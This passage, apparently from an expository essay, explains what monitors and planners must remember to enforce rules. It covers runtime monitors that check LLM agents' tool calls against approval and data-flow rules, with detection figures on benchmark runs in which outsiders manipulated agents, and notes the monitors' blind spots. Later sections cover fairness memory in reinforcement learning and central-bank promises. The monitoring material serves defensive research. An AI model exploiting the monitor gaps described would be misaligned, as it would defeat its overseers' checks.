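2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every breach shows up after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. The Chinese Wall is one, since the adviser breaks it as soon as they open a competitor's files.

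A monitor cannot enforce a duty to act eventually just by stopping an agent's actions. Suppose a seller must provide a service after a customer pays. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can still do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come, so the seller has never definitely broken the rule. Stopping the seller at any point would only guarantee that the service never arrives.

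A deadline gives the breach a definite moment, but stopping the agent still doesn't fulfil the promise. If the deadline is in seconds, it will pass even if the monitor stops the seller. If it is counted in the agent's own steps, the monitor can prevent a breach by freezing the agent just before the step that would be late. The coffee robot would then stand still forever without delivering any coffee, though its promise would technically be unbroken.

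*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes *edit automata*, more powerful monitors that can hold back an agent's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could hold the customer's payment until the seller delivers.

Some safety properties, such as never withdrawing more than was deposited, need unlimited memory. Schneider expected real security rules to need only a modest amount, and he is clearly right about the Chinese Wall.

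### Remembering what happened but not when

The adviser's record leaves out the order of events. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it stores only the set of events that have occurred. These rules include the Chinese Wall and a rule that sorts programs by what they do. Under the second rule, a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser from then on and may not read the user's own files.

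Fong's example of a rule that such a monitor can't enforce has four events, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and permits them only in the order $abcd$ or $badc$. Such a rule could arise when two firms bid for a contract. Firm A presents ($a$), Firm B presents ($b$), and later each answers questions ($c$ for A, $d$ for B). They may present in either order, but must answer in the order in which they presented. After both presentations the monitor's record is $\{a, b\}$, whichever firm went first, so the monitor has to let either firm answer first. It therefore also permits $abdc$ and $bacd$, which break the rule.

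The monitor's record can take 16 values, more than the eight states an automaton needs to enforce the rule. The monitor still fails because its record uses some of those values for combinations that never occur and doesn't store the one bit it needs, which is who went first.

Fong also shows that a monitor can sometimes enforce more rules by erasing entries from its set. Suppose an assistant may publish a document only if the last thing anyone did to it was a review. After an edit and a review, the set contains both "edit" and "review", and a second edit doesn't change it. A monitor that erases "review" when it records an edit, and "edit" when it records a review, can distinguish the history before the second edit from the history after it. But Fong proves that some enforceable rules remain beyond such a monitor, whatever it erases.

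These results depend on what counts as an event. If each event includes its position in the sequence, the set determines the whole order, and a monitor of this kind can enforce anything that Schneider's can. But the set then grows with every event, so it no longer saves memory.

### Rules for agents that call software tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. In 2026 many groups built monitors that check each call before it runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sort the rules for such monitors by how much of the past each rule involves.

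| Kind of rule | Example | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Never delete anything in the data folder | Nothing |
| Earlier data | Pay only accounts that have appeared in the user's records | The accounts seen so far |
| Time limit | Export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent | When the user last consented |

They put rules about the meaning of free text in a fourth group, which monitors of this kind can't judge.

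Some widely used tools can, by themselves, handle only rules that can be checked from a single call. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, is stateless by design, which limits its use where the order of actions matters, according to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026).

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for some type of risky act, such as a payment or a deletion. They tested the rules on recordings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, doing simulated office and banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged calls by type alone. They flagged 70% of the runs in which an outsider had got the agent to do something harmful, but also 29% of the harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97% of the harmful runs and 79% of the harmless ones, because harmless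 banking tasks also move money.

The approvals were missing in AgentDojo because the user speaks only once, at the start, and never gets a chance to approve anything. In another benchmark, τ-bench, the user and the agent take turns, and 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. So a rule about approvals needs both a monitor that remembers them and a task designed so that the user can give them.

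**Earlier data.** The rule about payments in the table reads

$$\Box\,\forall p\,\bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)\bigr),$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some time in the past". When Kekatos and colleagues used it in place of their general rule on payments, it flagged 24% of harmless banking runs instead of 44%, while the share of harmful runs it caught fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs in that comparison. But among 700 from a range of models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

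As with the adviser's clients, the monitor needs the set of known accounts but not their order. However, nobody can list all possible account numbers in advance, so a finite table of states isn't enough. *Trident* (2026) adds *registers*, slots that hold values such as an account number, to a finite automaton. It fills them only after a tool call succeeds, so they record what happened rather than what the agent attempted. That is usually the right choice, but it needs care with rules such as "make this change at most once", an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026). If a tool makes the change but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again, and a monitor still waiting for confirmation could let the second attempt through.

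Several of these systems have the limit that Schneider identified. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call if it and the calls before it form the beginning of a permitted sequence. *Trident* also accepts any beginning of a permitted sequence, even if the agent never finishes it. An agent that stops halfway through a refund has broken no rule in either system.

Other monitors deal with the problem of Ann and Ben, in which data moves from one file to another. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) credits the security models of that era, including the Chinese Wall, with the insight that "data carries restrictions forward". *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with labels. In its example, an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether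 allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label from public to sensitive.

With two labels, this takes one bit for each file and one for whatever the agent has read, however many copies it makes. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a graph of all events, with links from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. The monitor can therefore check conditions that a simple label can't express, such as whether an action depends on an approval from the current session, but the graph grows with every event.

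Labels can also be stricter than the facts justify. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. This causes some false alarms. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every harmful run whose actions it could trace, but it also stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other.

There is much less evidence about rules with time limits. Kekatos and colleagues measured detection on three sets of recordings, but none includes the time of each event, so they tried these rules only on short logs they wrote themselves. Their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. These tests show that software can check such rules, but they don't measure how often real agents break them or how many false alarms to expect.

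How much memory these rules need depends on their wording. The consent rule needs one time per item of data, but *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that needs far more. The rule blocks any transfer that would raise a team's spending for the past 24 hours above a limit. Like the truck driver's rule, it uses a moving window, so in general the monitor has to store the time and amount of each payment from the past day, in one record for the whole team.

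Duties to act later need other methods. *ActPlane* (2026) can remind an agent instead of blocking it, for example to rerun a code generator after changing the generator's input file. *Agentproof* (2026) checks a workflow's plan before anything runs. Its 15 test rules include "after a deployment, someone eventually approves it" and "anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it", and it turns all 15 into finite automata. Schneider left methods of this sort out of his analysis because they use information about possible future steps, which a monitor doesn't have. They require a designer to lay out the possible steps in advance, but many agents decide what to do as they go.

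### The case for a separate memory, and its limits

The main reason to put the record in a monitor is that the competitor's files then stay closed even if the agent forgets the rule, misreads its instructions or loses its notes. For this to work, Schneider requires that every relevant act pass through the monitor and that the agent be unable to alter the monitor's memory.

A monitor can also store far less than the agent does. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that checks a fixed list of facts, including whether the agent is still waiting for an approval, instead of the whole history. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) merges equivalent histories, but only to judge what is allowed. The language model may behave differently after two such histories, so the method still gives it the full text.

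Small, fixed rules are also easier to verify. *LEANGUARD* includes a computer-checked proof that its rule-checker gives the right verdict on every possible history. Nobody can prove anything similar about a language model given the rule in its instructions.

The proof covers only the history that the monitor has recorded. Brewer and Nash say that their system counts only information that the adviser has opened on the computer. If she learned Bank 1's plans in her previous job, her row in the table is blank, and she can open Bank 2's files. Similarly, Schneider points out that a rule against a program sending messages works only if its designer has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Tether can't follow data in detail through a database or a background program, though it can detect and block calls to them.

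Free text is a harder problem, and it also dates back to 1989, when Brewer and Nash let all advisers read *sanitised* information, which disguises the company it describes. Whether a disguise works depends on what the text means and what the reader already knows, but Brewer and Nash assume that it does. Kekatos and colleagues had the same difficulty with R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their general rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, compared with 16% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as bad advice or leaked personal details. A monitor that checks only which tool the agent called can't distinguish these from other messages.

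*Sapien* uses a language model as a classifier to answer questions about meaning. *ActGov* uses a language model to turn text into one of a few fixed values, such as whether the user supplied a particular account number, and leaves the decision to fixed rules. This limits what the model can get wrong, but the rules cannot detect its mistakes. If the model wrongly reports that the user supplied the number, the monitor may approve a payment it should have blocked.

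## Sharing goods fairly over time

Someone who shares goods among several people has to remember how each has fared. Suppose a health agency has 80,000 doses of vaccine for countries A and B and can ship 20,000 a month. It could send the first two shipments to A and the last two to B, or split every shipment equally. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but if A goes first, people in B wait two months for any vaccine, and some may fall ill in the meantime.

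*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that fairness is often non-Markovian, like the coffee robot's reward. COVAX, the international programme that distributed COVID-19 vaccines, faced the same problem in practice. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

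### When to compare the shares

In Alamdari and colleagues' framework, a *status function* scores how well each party has done so far, for example by counting its doses. A second function combines these scores into a single measure of fairness, such as the gap between the two countries' scores. Long-term fairness depends only on the final measurement. Periodic fairness uses measurements at regular intervals, such as every two months, and anytime fairness uses one after every step. Bounded fairness uses measurements taken whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after every million doses.

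| Monthly shipments | Gap in January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Half to each, every month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three plans pass a test of long-term fairness. Alternating the shipments also passes a check every two months, but only splitting them passes a check every month. The timing of the checks can add to what the agency must remember. If the check is every two months, the agency needs one more bit to track whether the month is odd or even, unless it has a calendar.

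The agency may need to remember who went first even after both countries have received the same number of doses. Under the plan A, A, B, B, country A is ahead of the average share by 10,000 doses in January, 20,000 in February and 10,000 in March. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up such deviations over time, so that unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in the other. The sum here is 40,000 dose-months in A's favour. If the agency wants to offset this by sending the next year's vaccines to B first, it must remember that figure after April.

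Anytime fairness is harder when goods can't be divided. Somebody has to get the first doughnut, so a rule for sharing doughnuts must tolerate a gap of at least one. If people value the goods differently, limiting everyone's envy to one item at every step can rule out every efficient allocation, according to a 2025 proof cited in *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026). An allocation is efficient if no change could benefit one person without harming another.

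### When finite memory is enough

State augmentation can make a status function depend only on the present. Write $h_t$ for the history, $s_t$ for the state of the world and $m_t$ for a memory state with finitely many possible values. The aim is to find a memory and a function $f$ such that, after every history,

$$U(h_t) = f(s_t, m_t),$$

where $U$ is the status function. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this is possible if $U$ takes only finitely many values and, for each value, the histories that lead to it form a regular language, which is a set of event sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. They call such a status function *value-regular*. They also prove the converse: if a finite memory of this kind exists, the status function must be value-regular.

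The proof of the first theorem uses one automaton for each possible status, all running side by side. The memory state is the list of all the automata's current states. Every history has exactly one status, so exactly one automaton accepts it, and that automaton identifies the status.

For the converse, suppose a finite memory works. There are finitely many pairs of world state and memory state, and each pair has one status, so the status takes finitely many values. The augmented process also has finitely many states and reads events one at a time, so it can serve as the automaton for any chosen value by accepting whenever it reaches a pair with that status.

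A running total of doughnuts fails the test because it can take infinitely many values, but a status with few values can fail too. Suppose a server only wants to know whether child A is ahead of child B, behind or level. This status has three values, but no finite memory is enough to track it because each possible lead is a separate class, just as each possible balance is under the rule against withdrawing more than one has deposited.

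The difficulty disappears when sharing stops after a fixed number of steps. With a box of 24 doughnuts and three children, there are only

$$\binom{27}{3} = 2{,}925$$

possible combinations of totals, including those from partway through, and remembering one takes about 11.5 bits. A box of 24,000 would take about 41 bits. Storage is therefore rarely the obstacle in practice. Long horizons cause more trouble for an agent that has to learn from experience what to do with each combination.

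Knowing everyone's status may not be enough to choose well. For example, Alamdari and colleagues point out that the best policy can also depend on how many steps remain.

### Three children taking turns

Taking turns needs much less memory than counting. Suppose three children, A, B and C, each get one doughnut per round, in an order that can change from round to round. The server needs to remember only who has had a doughnut in the current round: nobody, A, B, C, A and B, A and C, or B and C. When the last child gets hers, the server can forget the round. These seven states take just under 3 bits, and $n$ children need $2^n - 1$ states.

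A server who keeps full counts distinguishes totals of (1, 0, 0) from totals of (8, 7, 7). These histories are equivalent under the turn-taking rule, because in both only A has had a doughnut in the current round. The counts keep growing, but the seven states are always enough to follow the rule.

The memory needed depends on how strict the rule is about order. If the rule fixes the order as A, B, C, the server needs only three states, to remember whose turn is next. Papadopoulos and colleagues define a stricter rule, *perfect alternation*, under which any three doughnuts in a row must go to three different children. The order of the first round must then repeat forever, but the rule doesn't specify that order. The server must therefore remember the last two recipients in order, which takes ten states, including those for the first two doughnuts. Every child waits equally long between doughnuts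 under this rule. Under the seven-state rule, A could go first in one round and last in the next, with four doughnuts going to other children in between.

Agents can have enough memory to take turns and still fail to. Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated learning agents competing for a jar of honey. An agent that reached the jar alone got the full reward, several arriving together got small shares, and nobody got anything if everyone arrived at once. Some agents could see who had won the previous time. That is enough for a perfect rotation if each agent waits for a particular other agent to win before going for the jar, but they couldn't communicate to agree on an order.

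The learners did worse than agents that moved at random on a score that rewarded exclusive wins by different agents. Learners that didn't remember the last winner scored 20% lower than random agents in groups of two and 92% lower in groups of ten. Learners that did remember scored 76% lower in groups of five and 10% lower in groups of ten. The problem was hard to see from total payoffs, because the lowest total payoff was often more than 90% of the highest.

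### Keeping only the differences

The server could also subtract the smallest count from every child's count. If she serves the children in strict turns, this gives the same seven states, because each child is either level with the lowest or one ahead. If some children are away at times and she lets gaps reach two, there are $3^3 - 2^3 = 19$ states. If the gaps can grow indefinitely, there is no limit to how much she may need to remember.

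Subtracting the smallest count from every child's total discards how much each child has had. Totals of (1, 0, 0) and (8, 7, 7) both become (1, 0, 0). This doesn't matter if the rule is only about differences between totals. It does matter if no child may have more than twice as many as another, because (1, 0, 0) breaks that rule and (8, 7, 7) doesn't.

The lost information can also change the best choice when fairness competes with something else. *Nash welfare* measures fairness by multiplying everyone's scores together, or equivalently by adding their logarithms. Alamdari and colleagues use

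$$W = \sum_i \ln(u_i + 1),$$

where $u_i$ is the number of doughnuts that person $i$ has had. At (1, 0, 0), giving the next doughnut to B instead of A makes $W$ higher by 0.29. At (8, 7, 7), it makes $W$ higher by only 0.01. If B is sitting further away and the walk costs the server 0.1 on the same scale, she should serve B in the first case and A in the second. She can't do both if she remembers only the differences.

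People who share rides usually track differences. Suppose two members of a group travel together each day and one of them drives. Each person's balance is the number of times she has driven minus the number of times she has been a passenger. A simple rule is that whoever has the lower balance drives. *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this rule no balance in a group of $n$ people ever goes above $n$ or below $-n$, whichever pairs travel and however long they continue. With five people, each balance lies between −5 and 5. The balances add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and there are at most $11^4 = 14{,}641$ combinations. The rule therefore keeps the record under 14 bits, however many journeys the group makes.

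*Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary* (Lei, 2026) gives a method that partly randomises who drives. If the sequence of pairs doesn't depend on those random choices, the largest imbalance after $T$ journeys is, with high probability, at most about a constant times $(\log T)^{1/3}$. For large groups, this can be much smaller than the imbalance under the simple rule. But the method needs far more memory, because it also has to track how likely it was to reach every possible set of balances.

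A record of differences can also protect people who lend things. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three agents pool resources, each contributing one unit per round. The agents could be labs that each contribute one computer per day. Labs 1 and 2 want two computers every day, while lab 3 wants none for two days and six on the third. A rule without memory that shares the computers as equally as possible each day gives labs 1 and 2 four computer-days each and lab 3 only one. With a ledger of credits, lab 3 can reclaim the two computer-days it lent by getting all three computers on the third day, and every lab ends with three computer-days.

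Using the past in this way gives the labs a reason to misreport their needs. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats agents alike can honour such credits, keep every useful computer in use and also ensure that honest reporting is always the best policy.

### Learning to share

Alamdari and colleagues tested how different memories affect learning in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the doughnut goes to waste if the server picks someone who isn't there. The reward at each step is the Nash welfare $W$, or zero if a doughnut goes to waste.

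| Learner | What it remembers |
|---|---|
| Full | Every customer's count |
| Min | Every count minus the smallest |
| Reset | Every count, starting again from zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | Whatever a recurrent neural network learns to retain |
| FairQCM | Every customer's count, while learning from each event many times |

FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) adapts a technique that reward machines make possible, learning from imagined cases. Suppose three customers' doughnut counts are (3, 1, 2) and the server gives B a doughnut, making them (3, 2, 2). Customers come and go regardless of the counts, so the same event would have turned (4, 2, 3) into (4, 3, 3), and the server can calculate the reward for that too. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM added 32 imagined experiences to each real one, raising every count by one or two.

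Alamdari and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions for this kind of learning, FairQCM converges to an optimal policy if it stores a separate value for each combination of state and action. The learner must choose the imagined memory states before it sees the outcome. If it imagined extra cases only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate how often people win.

FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare of the five learners. The recurrent network did better than some of the others and quickly learned not to waste doughnuts. The full counts have nearly 97 million possible combinations, while 1,000 episodes of training contain only 100,000 steps, so it makes sense that a learner would benefit from using each step more than once.

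Min and Reset have a different problem, because their memory doesn't determine the reward. For example, Min stores the same differences for the counts (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 5, 5, 5, 5), because in both cases one customer is one doughnut ahead of the other four. But the reward is 0.69 in the first case and 9.11 in the second.

In the other experiment, a bank makes one loan at each of 40 steps, choosing from two applicants in group A and two in group B. Each applicant in A starts with a 50% chance of repaying, and each in B starts with a 90% chance. An applicant's chance rises by 10 percentage points after a repayment and falls by 10 after a default, within limits. The bank wants the two groups to receive equal numbers of loans, but faces a large penalty if it misses a profit target of 10%. Fairness here depends only on the difference between the groups' totals, so FairQCM used the same memory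 as Min. FairQCM again had the best fairness scores, and all the learners met the profit target.

These results show that FairQCM needs fewer real events to learn, but not that it needs less computation. In the doughnut shop, each FairQCM update used 2,048 experiences, while each Full, Min or Reset update used 64.

### Letting the past fade

A proposal from 2025 limits the memory by giving less weight to older treatment. If a person receives $u_t$ at step $t$, her record becomes

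$$z_t = \gamma z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a doughnut loses about half its weight in seven steps. If nobody can receive more than one doughnut per step, no record ever exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.

A bounded record can still take infinitely many values. If $\gamma$ is 1/2 and a child gets either one doughnut or none at each step, the binary digits of her exact record encode her whole history. The memory is finite only if the records are rounded. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rounding to intervals of 0.1, each child's record has about 100 levels, however long the sharing continues. Three children then have about a million combinations of levels, far more than the 2,925 combinations of exact totals for a box of 24 doughnuts. At this precision, discounting saves memory only once there are about 180 doughnuts to share.

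Averages don't solve the problem, because although a child's average per step can't exceed one doughnut, updating it requires the number of steps so far, which grows without limit. After 1,000 steps, a new doughnut changes the average by only about a thousandth, so a learner can hardly detect the effect of its choice.

In the proposal's simulations, a learner shared two goods among ten agents at every step. Eight agents valued a good at between 0 and 1. The other two always valued it at 0.8 or more, so a learner that maximised only total value would keep favouring them. A learner without memory produced high inequality. One given exact totals shared fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 it did no better than the one without memory. With a suitable $\gamma$, learners with discounted records kept inequality low even in the longest runs. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 was enough for Nash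 welfare, while a measure that depended only on the worst-off agent required 0.99.

The experiment measured inequality from exact totals in every case, so discounting didn't simply hide it. But each learner had only a million steps of practice (100 runs of 10,000 steps), and some of the weaker learners were still improving at the end. The results show that exact totals are slow to learn from, but they don't show that exact totals make fair sharing impossible. The experiment also didn't test a record of differences, which can stay small without losing any information that matters to equality.

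One objection to discounting is that old unfairness eventually stops counting. Suppose A gets the first ten doughnuts and B gets none. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's record is then 6.5 and B's is zero. A server who tries to keep the records equal will give B the next five doughnuts and then alternate, so A stays five or six doughnuts ahead forever. A server with exact counts would give B the next ten.

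The paper's reply, which cites research on forgiveness and on reactions to past violence, is that people also give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. It adds that a designer can choose how quickly past events lose weight, and that recent treatment always keeps some influence. This explains why people might accept a discounted rule, but not why B should get only half of what she missed. The experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because its two advantaged agents kept their advantage throughout. A short memory can correct unfairness that continues, because new evidence keeps arriving, but the experiment included no early injustice that then stopped.

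A designer could instead ignore everything before a certain point. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measures fairness over a chosen number of past interactions, and warns that fairness over a short period doesn't guarantee it over a long one, or the reverse. If three children share seven doughnuts a week and child A always gets the extra one, A gets only one more than each of the others in a week, but 52 more in a year. The children could also end the year with equal totals even if A got every doughnut for the first four months.

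Whether a past event should count for less over time depends on why it mattered. A 34-hour rest clears a truck driver's record of hours worked because the limit on hours guards against tiredness, which rest is supposed to remove. A loan should keep its full value because the lender is owed just as much after waiting. If lab 3's credits lost a tenth of their value every day, the other labs could halve their debt by delaying repayment for a week.

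## A central bank's promise to make up for missed inflation

A lab that lends out its computers has to trust the other labs to honour its credits, though they would gain by forgetting the debt once they have used the machines. Governments face the same temptation whenever a promise has its intended effect before it has to be kept. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policy can be the best one available when a government announces it but no longer look best when the time comes to act. A planner who then decides from the present situation alone will break the promise. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

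One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, but if people did, it would rather pay for dams than let their houses flood. If it announced that it would never build dams and people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But people can predict what the government will prefer once the houses are standing, so they build on the plain and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A country encourages inventors by promising them some years without competitors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it.

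In these examples, Kydland and Prescott's planner considers the whole future and never changes its goals, unlike someone who puts off an unpleasant job every morning because they give extra weight to today's effort. But the promise works by changing what people do before the planner acts. If the planner recalculates after people have decided, it leaves out the promise's main benefit. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that this can happen even when all households are identical and their interests don't conflict.

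Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment $u$ falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only when inflation $x$ is higher than people expected:

$$u = u^* + \lambda\,(x^e - x),$$

where $x^e$ is expected inflation and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, each point of unemployment costs society 4, and inflation of $x$ points costs $x^2$. Once people have formed their expectations, the first point of inflation costs 1 and saves 4, the second costs 3 more and saves 4, and a third would cost 5 more. The government therefore chooses 2% inflation. But people can work this out too, so they expect 2%, and unemployment stays at its natural rate. Society pays 4 for the inflation and gets nothing in return. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would avoid that cost.

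Control theory can be used for economic planning even when people form expectations this way, although Kydland and Prescott concluded that it could not. Later economists made it work through state augmentation, which here means adding the promise to the description of the present.

### Storing a promise as one number

A patent office needs to remember only a countdown for each patent, like the coffee robot's. Promises whose terms depend on later events seem much harder to store, and Kydland and Prescott note that the most general policies depend on everything observed so far.

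In 1987 Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava found a much smaller memory for one such case, a long-term contract with a worker whose effort her employer can't see. The employer needs to remember only the *promised value*, meaning what the rest of the contract is worth to her, with later payments counting for less. If $v_t$ is the value promised today, $c_t$ the payment now and $\beta$ the discount factor, then

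$$v_t = c_t + \beta\, v_{t+1}.$$

The value promised today equals the payment now plus the discounted value promised for tomorrow. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the promise is worth 10.

| Payment now | Value promised for tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

The promise behaves like a debt with interest. An employer who pays 1 twice still owes 10, as does one who pays nothing at first and 2.11 the next time, so the two histories are equivalent. Together, the promised value and the present state of the world form an information state.

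When the future is uncertain, $v_{t+1}$ becomes an average, and the employer can use this to reward effort. Suppose a saleswoman has an 80% chance of a good month if she works hard and 50% if she doesn't, and hard work costs her 0.5. Her employer pays her 1.5 and promises a value of 10.4 after a good month or 8.4 after a bad one. Hard work raises the discounted value she can expect by $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 2 = 0.54$, slightly more than it costs her, so she does it. The original promise of 10 also holds:

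$$1.5 - 0.5 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10.4 + 0.2 \times 8.4) = 10.$$

Next month the employer needs only the new figure, not her sales record.

If the employer can never pay more than 2 at a time, it cannot keep a promise worth more than 20, the value of paying 2 forever. A promise worth 19 therefore rules out paying nothing now, because the debt would grow to 21.1. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1990) gave a general method for finding which values the parties to a repeated game can promise. It starts with a range that is certainly too wide, such as 0 to 30. With at most 2 now and 30 tomorrow, the employer can deliver at most $2 + 0.9 \times 30 = 29$, so the method removes everything above 29. Repeating the step lowers the limit to 28.1, then 27.29, and eventually to 20. Each round also removes any value that the parties could deliver only through acts that one of them would rather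 not do. The resulting range never changes, so it belongs with the rule text, like the reserves under a spending cap.

### Storing a promise as a weight

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, developed another compact memory. They study problems in which a constraint today depends on what will happen later, such as "she must expect enough from this agreement to stay in it". The best plan for such a problem doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation, the step-by-step condition behind dynamic programming. Their method uses the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much the planner would gain from loosening the constraint slightly. In the simplest case, the planner adds this multiplier to the weight it gives that person's interests from then on:

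$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the person's weight and $\gamma_t$ the multiplier, which is zero if the constraint makes no difference.

Suppose two farmers, A and B, pool their harvests as insurance, and either can leave. Each values income by its logarithm, so a planner does best to split the total in proportion to their weights, which start at 1 each. One year A's harvest is so good that she would leave rather than accept half the total. If the multiplier on the constraint that she be willing to stay is 0.5, her weight rises to 1.5 and she gets 60%. She keeps that share in later years, until one of them again needs more to stay. If the planner went back to equal weights the next year, that would break the promise that kept her in the pool. The ratio of the two weights is the only thing the planner has to remember about past harvests.

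To use promised values, the planner must first find out which values it can promise, which becomes laborious with many parties. The multiplier method avoids that step, but the weights must identify a single plan. Suppose two people, A and B, value money in proportion to its amount and share 10 dollars. With equal weights, every split has the same weighted total, so the planner can't tell from the weights that it promised A 7 dollars, whereas a promised value would record the 7 directly. Cole and Kubler, in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, trace this failure to flat stretches in the set of best possible outcomes and use lotteries to extend the method to handle them.

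Both methods show what a planner must remember to carry out a promise, but they assume that the planner will keep it. A planner that can replace the stored number with whatever suits it today has the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's planner.

### What to do after two years at 1%

Many central banks aim for 2% inflation a year. Suppose inflation has been 1% for two years, so that prices are about 2% lower than they would have been on target. A bank could respond in at least three ways. It could ignore the misses and aim for 2% again. It could aim to return prices to the path they would have followed at 2% inflation, making up at most one percentage point a year. Or it could aim to keep average inflation over the latest three years at exactly 2%. If the bank hits its aim from year 3 onwards, inflation under each policy is as follows.

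| Year | Ignores past misses | Returns to a price path | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The first bank needs no memory of past inflation. The second needs to remember one number, the gap between actual prices and the path, and once the gap closes it needs no record of it. The third has to remember two yearly inflation figures, and its original misses recur every three years because each time a year at 4% drops out of the average, the bank needs another year at 4% to replace it.

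The order of past inflation figures matters under an average, as it does with truck drivers' hours, so the bank can't store just their total. If the bank records figures to a tenth of a point, it needs less than 8 bits to store a gap between −10 and 10 points. For a five-year average, it needs nearly 27 bits to store the four earlier figures if each lies between 0% and 10%.

An average inflation target requires little of the bank unless it sets a deadline. If the bank delivers 2% inflation for three years after the two bad years, its three-year average will be 2% without making up for the missed inflation, because the average no longer includes the bad years.

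The case for seeking 3% inflation after a period when it was too low is strongest when interest rates are near zero and the bank can hardly cut them further. If a borrower pays no interest and expects 1% inflation, her real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is −1%. If the bank persuades her that inflation will be 3%, the real rate falls to −3%, so she has more reason to borrow and spend. Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework*, an August 2026 commentary, credits this argument to a 2003 paper by Eggertsson and Woodford. It also cites Svensson's 1999 finding that targeting a price path can make inflation less variable.

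This is the kind of promise Kydland and Prescott described. It helps during the slump, but the bank has to deliver the extra inflation after the slump is over, when 2% would look better. The price gap records how much the bank still has to make up, but it doesn't grow while the bank delays. If the bank delivers only 2%, a gap of 2 points stays at 2, whereas an undelivered promise worth 10 grows to 11.1.

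A stored gap also preserves measurement errors. Suppose a faulty price index overstates one year's inflation by a point. A bank that ignores the past can forget the error the next year, but one that follows a price path will later aim for 1% inflation to correct an overshoot that never happened. Money and Banking warns that measurement gets worse after supply shocks, just when a bank most needs accurate figures.

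### The Federal Reserve's strategy from 2020 to 2025

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted a make-up strategy on August 27, 2020. Its rate-setting committee announced that it "seeks to achieve inflation that averages 2 percent over time", according to the Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020). After inflation had been persistently below 2%, the committee would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% "for some time".

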